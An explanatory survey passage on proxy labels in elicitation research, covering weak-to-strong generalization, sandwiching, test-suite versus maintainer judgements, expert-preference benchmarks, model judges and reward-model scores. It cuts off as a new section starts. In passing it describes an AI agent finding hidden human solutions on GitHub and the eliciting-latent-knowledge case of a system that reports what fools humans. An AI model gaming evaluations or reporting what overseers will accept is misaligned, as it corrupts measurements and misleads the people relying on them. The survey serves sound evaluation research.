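# Proxy labels for hard tasks in elicitation research: reward-model scores and their alternatives

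## What is a proxy label, and why does elicitation research need one?

A proxy label is a verdict on a piece of work (right or wrong, better or worse, 7 out of 10) that a researcher uses because the correct verdict is unavailable or too expensive to get. Elicitation researchers look for ways to get a language model to apply knowledge or skill it already has. Their methods are prompting, fine-tuning (training the model further on a chosen set of examples) and reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer). Researchers most want these methods for tasks that people cannot grade reliably. These tasks have no answer key, so researchers rely heavily on proxy labels.

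In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent, a language model that works in many steps with tools, the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage and rented processors, and it produced a full manuscript with code and a long series of experiments. No test suite can settle whether such a manuscript is sound, so the team asked the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, to review it as they would a conference submission. The original authors rejected both manuscripts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The study covers only two papers because grading in this depth takes days of an expert's time.

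Automatic reviews were easier to get than expert ones, but they conflicted. One automatic reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished PDF and a review form, never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The second copy agreed with the experts, but Kirgis and colleagues decline to call it accurate, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed with them on two bad papers.

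A trusted reference is more expensive for longer tasks, even when the criteria are clear. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two skilled people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks to measure human performance would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

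### Truth, gold and proxy

In this literature, a "hard" task is one that is hard to grade rather than hard to do. A proof that takes years to find but minutes to check is not hard in this sense. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Fuzziness alone causes little difficulty. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed, as it is when deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model.

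Ground truth is the correct label for an item, fixed by something more reliable than the method under test. A gold label is whatever label a study treats as correct, which may differ from the ground truth. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report accuracy as agreement with "golden" labels. For grade-school mathematics problems, those labels depend partly on a language model's check of the intermediate steps. For pairs of chatbot replies, the gold label is a majority vote of four people. Both choices are sensible, but the resulting labels can be wrong. A third task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, had more reliable labels, taken from the bloggers' own statements of their gender. Human annotators never contradicted themselves on this task but were right only 60% of the time.

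The common proxies on hard tasks come from reward models, model judges, experts and test suites. Developers train a reward model to score outputs, usually from people's comparisons of two answers. A reward model trained on such comparisons is also called a preference model. A model judge is a general language model that a researcher prompts to grade or compare outputs, without training it for that purpose. Experts can say which answer they prefer without establishing that it is correct. For software, a test suite runs the code and reports which checks pass.

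In agentic tasks, which an agent carries out in many steps with tools, researchers must also choose whether to label the trajectory or the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the trajectory as the complete record of one attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result, and the outcome as the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may end its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Even a check on the outcome can miss a good solution. In one flight-booking test the guide describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the test as written.

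### Where labels are missing

Unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels. The method of Wen and colleagues starts from a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The set should also obey simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right. Other methods search the network's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Both approaches assume that the model already learned the concept in pretraining and that the concept stands out. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, their method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

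In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model on easy items, which have reliable labels, and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this strategy in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People see only the camera feed, and a clever enough plan could fool the camera. But they can label scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and everything that happens is easy to see, and train the system to answer questions about those scenes. Bowkis and colleagues call the easy task a "training proxy". A training proxy is a substitute task whose labels may be entirely correct, whereas a proxy label is an unreliable label for the hard task itself.

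Weak-to-strong generalization starts from low-quality labels that cover the hard items. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) considered a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code for a human who cannot tell whether the code is safe. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human. They fine-tuned it on ground truth, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The hope is that the student will surpass its supervisor. The small model's mistakes are systematic. They depend on the content of the item, so a capable student can learn to reproduce them, which it could not do with random mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later work has kept this design.

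### Accuracy, AUROC and performance gap recovered

Accuracy is the share of items on which a method's answer matches the label. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 99 of 100 command sequences are safe, a detector that labels every sequence safe is 99% accurate, but it is useless because it misses the only unsafe one.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this by measuring ranking. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious sequence a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, while random guessing and a detector that passes everything both score 0.5. AUROC requires items of both kinds, so it could not have been calculated for the automatic reviewers from the two rejected manuscripts. It also doesn't determine the score above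 which a sequence should be labeled "malicious" rather than "safe".

For weak-to-strong experiments Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's performance, "student" is the performance of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is the performance of the same strong model trained on gold labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, which means the student has closed half the gap. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, and one that performs worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

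PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. Supervisor, student and ceiling scores of 98, 99 and 100% also give a PGR of 0.5, but on a 200-item test the student would get only two more items right than the supervisor. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, it set aside four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, leaving almost no gap to recover.

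### The jobs a label does

A single experiment can use labels for several purposes. EleutherAI uses ground truth to train the supervisor, then uses the supervisor's predictions to train the student. It also uses the supervisor's predictions on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, and ground truth on a further set to measure the result. Labels can thus be used to train a model, measure a result, or choose between methods, settings of one method, or stages of one training run. A proxy that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

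Suppose a supervisor's labels are right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items. They may still be good enough to train on, since students in these experiments regularly outperform their supervisors. But scoring students against these labels would rank a student that copies the supervisor above one that gets every item right, because the first agrees with the labels on all 100 items and the second on only 60.

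Using the same labels for selection is risky for a related reason. Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy on ground truth sometimes began to fall before training ended, because the student had started to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A stopping rule based only on the supervisor's labels cannot detect that fall, since agreement with the supervisor may still be rising.

Expert review, by contrast, is too slow for training. The authors who graded the two manuscripts for Kirgis and colleagues gave a usable measurement, but nobody could train an agent on one verdict every few days. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) combine expert feedback with a proxy reward. They train a model against the proxy, stop at over-optimisation, when a higher proxy score no longer means better output, and get new feedback from the experts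 before the next round.

Researchers can also use labels to make choices within methods that nominally need none. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Unsupervised training gives such a probe a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true". Following earlier practice, the researchers picked the end with the higher AUROC, which requires true labels to compute. They also read the activations from the layer where one of the methods had done best on labelled mathematics problems. They disclose both choices in the paper. On a task with no labels, researchers would have to guess or find at least a few trusted labels to guide these choices.

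### Failures that go unnoticed

These methods matter most on tasks that have no labels, but researchers need labels to test them. PGR, for example, requires gold labels both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no ground truth for tasks only superhuman models can solve, and that they allowed themselves to use ground truth for scientific purposes. They also checked their methods against it many times while improving them, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets to limit the effect of those checks on their results. A researcher working on a real hard task could not make such checks during development.

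The vault example shows why a system can do well on labelled items and still fail on items that people can't label correctly. Christiano and colleagues compare two systems that could come out of the same training. One reports what the AI has inferred about the diamond, and the other reports what a human would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers on every scene that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss and test score on those scenes. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the camera, which is the case the system was meant to handle. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the second system, because it reproduces the mistakes and so fits the labels better.

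Canavan and colleagues explain why this matters in practice for unsupervised methods. Someone might use such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that humans would not notice. No one could check its outputs on those cases, so its inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". When an ordinary classifier fails in use, people can at least identify its errors.

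When a hard task has no known answers, researchers usually test their method on a similar task that does, withholding the answers from the method and using them only to score it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot, or research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends. The results support conclusions about the real task only to the extent that the two tasks are alike. Canavan and colleagues argue that the customary datasets make the test too easy: truth is their most conspicuous feature, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer. EleutherAI's researchers, whose results varied strongly between datasets, concluded that even when a model happens to generalise in the desired direction, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

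## Which labels can stand in for the truth on a hard task?

Researchers can either switch to a task where correct answers are available, as they do with hidden truth and sandwiching, or keep the hard task and accept a label that measures something narrower than correctness.

| Label | What it measures | Cost | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth: answers that the researcher knows and the method does not | Correctness on a task that resembles the hard one | Low when a dataset already exists | Too favourable, because tasks with answer keys tend to be cleaner than the real one |
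| Sandwiching: non-experts supervise a model, then experts or an answer key grade the result | How well supervisors manage without the experts' knowledge | Many hours from non-experts, plus the experts' review | Too favourable if the non-experts lack only time or a few facts |
| Test suites and other programmed checks | Whether the output passes the checks that someone wrote | High to write, almost nothing to run | Too lenient on quality, too strict where a test demands one particular solution |
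| Expert scores or preferences | What a qualified person thinks after a limited time with the work | Minutes to hours of skilled time per item | Noisy, with a lean towards longer work |
| Model judges, with or without a rubric | How well the output fits a model's reading of its instructions | Small per item | Swayed by length, order of presentation and literal answers to the question |
| Reward-model scores | Predicted human preference | Many human comparisons at the start, then very little | Repeats the biases of the people who made the comparisons |
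| Agreement among models | Whether separate answers match | Several model runs, no labels | Too favourable when the models share a mistake |
| Survival of criticism | Whether rival models found a fault that a checker confirmed | Model runs, plus human time on disputed points | Too favourable when the critics miss faults |

### Hidden truth

In a hidden-truth experiment, such as those by Wen et al. and Burns et al., the researcher scores a method against an answer key that the method never sees. The key takes little effort to obtain when a dataset already exists, and most of its answers are right.

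A model may still be able to find an answer that the researcher has hidden. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave an AI agent programming tasks from public projects whose human solutions were already online. In several runs, the agent found the human solution on GitHub. METR threw out those runs, then checked the other attempts at the same tasks by hand and found a few more such cases.

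Some tasks have no answer key even years later. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rejects court rulings as labels for the quality of legal briefs, because the facts or the law can decide a case however good the brief is. A grader whose verdicts matched the rulings might only be good at spotting strong cases. Instead, the researchers had a model write each document at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order before any lawyer read them. The drawback is that anything else that changes along with quality becomes part of the label, and here the better documents were also longer.

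### Sandwiching

Sandwiching applies the same idea to supervision by people. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) set out the design and reported a first, simplified experiment. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts grade the result.

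Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has learned from far more medical research than any one doctor has, but also from outdated studies and bad advice on social media. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same, but they would have no sure way of knowing whether this had worked until the end, when doctors join and can judge the advice.

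The research has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust prompts or training until they believe the model is reliable. The experts then compare it with a version trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the technique and start again. They are looking for a technique that works the first time without an expert verdict, because no such verdict will be available for a model that surpasses every expert.

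In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key, which turns sandwiching into a hidden-truth test in which people are part of the method. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group of five answered 100 exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. Another group answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, not enough time to read the story. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

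These figures exclude two participants. In each group of five, one person working without the model scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on the exams, 89% against 49% on the stories) and above the model. Including these two would have violated the design, which requires supervisors who lack something the model can supply. The exclusions also show how narrow the usable range is, because with a better model or better-informed participants, the model no longer falls between the two groups of people.

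The story task also makes its participants non-experts by limiting their reading time. They could have answered the questions after half an hour of reading, and they can still recognise a good answer when the model points to the right passage. Someone who lacks the relevant science may not recognise a good answer even then, so success on the stories is weaker evidence about that case.

The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two follow-up studies that compared more structured forms of help with simply consulting the model. Neither found an overall advantage for the structured help, including the second, which gave participants extended time to check facts on the internet. One reason the researchers give is that people find it hard to improve on an already highly accurate model.

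More recent work uses expert judgments again. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user works with a model to write a document describing a piece of software that the user can't fully specify or check. An expert who took no part in the writing then judges how well the final document matches what the user wanted. Because the reference is an expert's opinion rather than a known answer, it has the weaknesses of expert labels.

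### Tests compared with maintainers

Open-source software is a good place to check a programmed label against human judgement, because project maintainers already decide whether to merge proposed changes, called pull requests, into the code. A benchmark that runs a test suite replaces their decision with a pass or a fail.

METR's 2025 study tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then manually reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

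Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. In one of the four, the main function was wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. Faults in testing, documentation and formatting were about as common in the 11 changes that failed, so a pass gave little information about them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. This is a rough estimate from people who had not written the original code.

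A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems graded by tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they did not know which changes came from AI.

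The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scored 34 / 68 = 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the problem.

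The 68% also shows how noisy a single maintainer's verdict is, even though such verdicts decide what enters the project. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections were probably over finishing touches. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the AI scores were still about half what the tests gave, so fussy reviewers don't fully explain the gap.

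The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR suspects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. If a new prompt got an agent to document its code and follow the project's style, maintainers would accept more of its work. Its test score might not change, though, and a researcher who looked only at the tests would then conclude that the prompt did nothing. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions may be a different size for current models.

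Tests can also be too strict and reject correct solutions. METR found little sign of this in SWE-bench Verified, where maintainers who looked at changes that had failed the tests found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. But people had already screened that benchmark for overly strict tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the newer SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter picked out suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

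Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The tests can be too strict because a developer writes them to confirm one particular change, and the benchmark then applies them to solutions the developer never imagined. Since test scores can be too low or too high, a researcher can't correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

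### Expert preferences: the TASTE benchmark

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used experts' preferences as the label for research proposals. They wanted to measure whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 took 93 real proposals for Anthropic's research fellowship and inferred a question that might have motivated each one. It then wrote and refined new proposals to answer such questions. The team kept 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

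Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their own scores. Because neither pair heard the other's discussions, the team could check one pair's preferences against the other's. Researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every five questions, which comes to 90 hours of their time in total.

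Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, close to chance. Preferences held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time. Neither discussion nor strong confidence alone reached that level. Agreement after discussion was 49% across all confidence levels, and strongly confident preferences before discussion matched only 59% of the time. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something that averaging could not. The samples are small, with 44 to 70 comparisons for each of the confident-rater figures.

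The team next kept only pairs of proposals that the labelling researcher had scored at least two points apart. For proposals answering the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. To get more comparisons, the team also paired proposals written for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both, so the team drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the labeller's discussion pair and checked whether these scores ranked the two proposals in the same order as the labeller's.

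This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. The other researchers' scores agree with the labels on 77% of these, excluding seven ties, and the benchmark uses this figure as its estimate of human performance. The 19 AI models tested scored between 41% and 60%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was the only one to do better than chance, and only narrowly.

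### What filtering for agreement removes

The 90 hours of rating yielded one usable label per hour, and what happened to the rest matters for interpreting the 77%. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal; in 9%, someone didn't know about earlier work; and in 6%, both researchers found the text confusing. Discussion can clear up these problems, which makes the label better.

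Other disagreements were about the research itself. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Careful reading can't settle these disagreements. A filter that drops the pairs on which researchers are unsure or divided for such reasons removes much of what makes judging research hard.

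The score filter also excludes comparisons between proposals of similar quality, which are most of the comparisons someone choosing projects from a shortlist will make. The filter requires a gap of two points, so two proposals that each scored a 2 or a 3 can never form a pair. Of the 1,071 overall scores in the full dataset, 776 were a 2 or a 3. A model could do well on TASTE, which tests whether it can tell good proposals from poor ones, and still be no use for choosing from a shortlist.

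Filtering by confidence also changes whose judgement the labels reflect. Each gold label comes from one researcher, and one person supplied 38 of the 92, down from 110 of 166 before the limit on repeated proposals. Four of the ten researchers supplied none, although their scores still helped to check the others' labels. A model that learned the most frequent contributor's tastes would gain an advantage that has little to do with judging research in general.

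The remaining labels are still uncertain. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons based on the other researchers' scores contradict the label. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, human agreement falls to about 70%, while Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap between the best model and the researchers shrinks from 17 points to 8, and 52 pairs are too few to measure an 8-point gap reliably.

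Leaving the ratings unfiltered doesn't solve the problem. In a separate exercise, the team asked researchers to compare proposals from its system with human-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but this is weak evidence that the system matched human researchers, because the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time. Almost any two methods will appear to tie when raters agree no more often than chance. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

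### Scores against a rubric, or a choice between two

TASTE collected scores and derived preferences from them. JudgmentBench compares two ways of collecting expert judgements. With a rubric, the expert awards or deducts points for a list of specific features. In comparative judgement, the expert picks the better of two documents.

Yang and colleagues took 30 realistic tasks from commercial law, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a clause in a warrant agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three intended levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level by instructing the model on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The same group used both methods,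 but no lawyer used both on the same task. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500.

Lawyers who compared two documents chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When lawyers scored documents with the rubric, the better document got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score.

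The difference looks much larger after pooling. For each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level. They combined the preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength so that the probability of preferring level A to level B is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two strengths. They then measured how well each resulting order matched the intended one, using Spearman's rank correlation. For three levels, this is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have changed places, and −1 for a complete reversal. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

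Preferences that are right 67% of the time can produce a nearly perfect order because pooling cancels random mistakes. There were on average 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers each had a 67% chance of choosing the better document, and chose independently, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, pooling its scores doesn't cancel the error, and the scores converge on the order the rubric favours. In this case the rubrics often favoured neither document, giving both the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels on a single criterion.

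Pooling also cannot cancel a mistake that the lawyers share. Choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a panel with only a mild preference for length could have produced the same near-perfect correlation. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They had originally preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time, but with the lengths reversed they preferred it 43.7% of the time, less often than the weaker one.

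The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, then

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. So about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance went with length, and for documents of equal length they would have picked the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although nobody scored the lengthened documents with a rubric, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The split also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Longer legal documents may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a document to a target length may change its quality.

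JudgmentBench therefore supports using comparisons rather than these particular rubrics to rank documents, but the size of the advantage is less certain than the correlations suggest. Unlike a preference, a rubric also records why a document lost points. A researcher who wants to know what an elicitation method improved may need that record, even if the total score is a poor guide to overall quality.

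### Labels produced by models

Researchers can also use a model in place of the expert. When GPT-5.4 judged the JudgmentBench documents, it too recovered the intended order better from comparisons than from rubrics. But its ordering agreed only modestly with the lawyers' ordering, with an average rank correlation of 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the lawyers more closely on comparisons, at 0.611, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for an expert.

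TASTE shows some of the ways model judges go wrong. The raters and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on that point. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on these pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

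Once trained, a reward model costs even less per item. Agreement among models requires no human judgement. If several answers to a question match, the researcher treats the shared answer as correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such signals, warns that errors are more likely to be shared when feedback depends less on independent evidence. If all copies of a model have learned the same misconception, they will agree on the same wrong answer, and adding more copies will provide no new information.

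Disagreement can be more useful, because people can use it to decide where to look. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label for problems whose full solutions nobody can check. One model answers a question and other models try to find a fault in the answer. Any fault they claim must be something a person can check without understanding the whole solution, such as a counterexample or a step that does not follow. A panel of models rules on each claim, and people decide if the panel is not unanimous. The answer counts as correct if no claim against it is upheld.

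Models also write some bad questions, which the method has to discard. The model that sets a question must answer it, and the team drops the question if any other model finds a confirmed fault in that answer or shows that the question is ambiguous. Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models, and the resulting rankings correlated well with those from ordinary benchmarks.

A confirmed fault shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed fault may only have faced weak critics. The label can also count against a right answer, because a critic can win by showing that the answer skips steps needed to check it. And the label works only where errors leave evidence that can be checked on its own, such as the bad step in a wrong proof. A research proposal that is merely less promising than another usually contains no such error, so for that kind of work researchers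 still have to ask experts which one they prefer.

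## What does a reward-model score measure when it is used as a label?

A reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, and its score predicts which answers the people (or models) who made those comparisons would prefer. The score doesn't show whether their preferences were right, or whether the prediction holds for new kinds of answers. Reward models are used because experts can compare only a few hundred documents, while training a chatbot takes hundreds of thousands of judgments. Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new answers.

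### From comparisons to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer someone preferred. The developer usually starts from a pretrained language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt with one answer at a time and gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula from JudgmentBench, rewritten in terms of the score difference, turns two scores into a probability:

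P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that someone prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's reward-model score minus B's. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 88% if it is 2 higher.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people actually preferred:

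loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other one, with the strongest push where the model is most wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the canonical way to build a reward model.

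The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking of those answers. Two reward models could fit the comparisons equally well while one scores answers to a cooking question around 2 and the other around 12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

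Comparisons between answers to different prompts would put the scores for those prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons. Under its assumptions, they also make annotators' labels more accurate, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But the common benchmarks and the preference datasets used to train most reward models compare answers to the same prompt.

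### Three ways to turn scores into labels

A researcher can turn reward-model scores into labels by taking the higher-scoring answer as the winner, calling every answer above a threshold good, or keeping only the pairs whose scores differ by a large enough margin. The invented scores below show how the resulting labels differ.

| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A is preferred | Pairwise winner | Threshold at 0 | Margin above 1 |
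|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 95% | A | Both good | A |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 62% | A | A good, B bad | Dropped |
| 3 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 88% | A | Both bad | A |

Counting only which response wins discards the size of the lead, so the near-tie on prompt 2 counts as much as the clear preference on prompt 1. This can reverse a comparison between two methods. If one assistant beats another by 0.1 on six prompts and loses by 3 on four, it has a 60% win rate but an average score 1.14 points lower.

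Taking the winner also forces a choice between equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally valid answers. It gives a reward model credit when the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among its scores for the right ones. A researcher who records only winners cannot make that check.

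A threshold makes labels depend on the constant that training does not fix. On prompt 3, adding 2 to both scores would leave the probabilities unchanged but change A's label from bad to good. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this effect in six open reward models. For each model, they set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human helpfulness ratings. The thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46 to 60% of a related dataset, HelpSteer2. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain some of the rise. However, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2 and almost none of the variation in the human ratings.

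Differences in score between prompts do carry some information about answer quality, though. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of HelpSteer answers, people had rated those answers 3.20 to 3.33 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's typical score before selecting lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained only on comparisons, so their raw scores evidently carried information about which prompts had better answers, even though the loss had not required it. A researcher can't count on this for a new model or dataset without checking it against some outside rating.

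Requiring a minimum margin between scores makes the remaining labels more reliable. If the probabilities in the table are accurate, the three pairwise winners are right 82% of the time on average, and the two that survive the filter are right 92% of the time. But the filter can discard much of a real dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two preference datasets in which language models had rated the answers. In both, about half the pairs differed by less than one rating point, so a one-point margin would remove them.

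Pang and colleagues found that close pairs gave the worst results when they trained a model to favour the better answer over the worse one, but helped when they trained it only to imitate the better answer. The filter had therefore been discarding useful training data, at least according to the model judges that graded these experiments. Using a margin to compare methods has the same drawback as TASTE's score filter because it removes close pairs, which two good methods often produce.

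### The Claude assistant experiments

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest example in elicitation research of a reward-model score used as the gold label. They asked whether labels that a model produces without supervision could replace human labels in training a general chatbot. No answer key covers everything people ask a chatbot, so they needed another way to grade the result.

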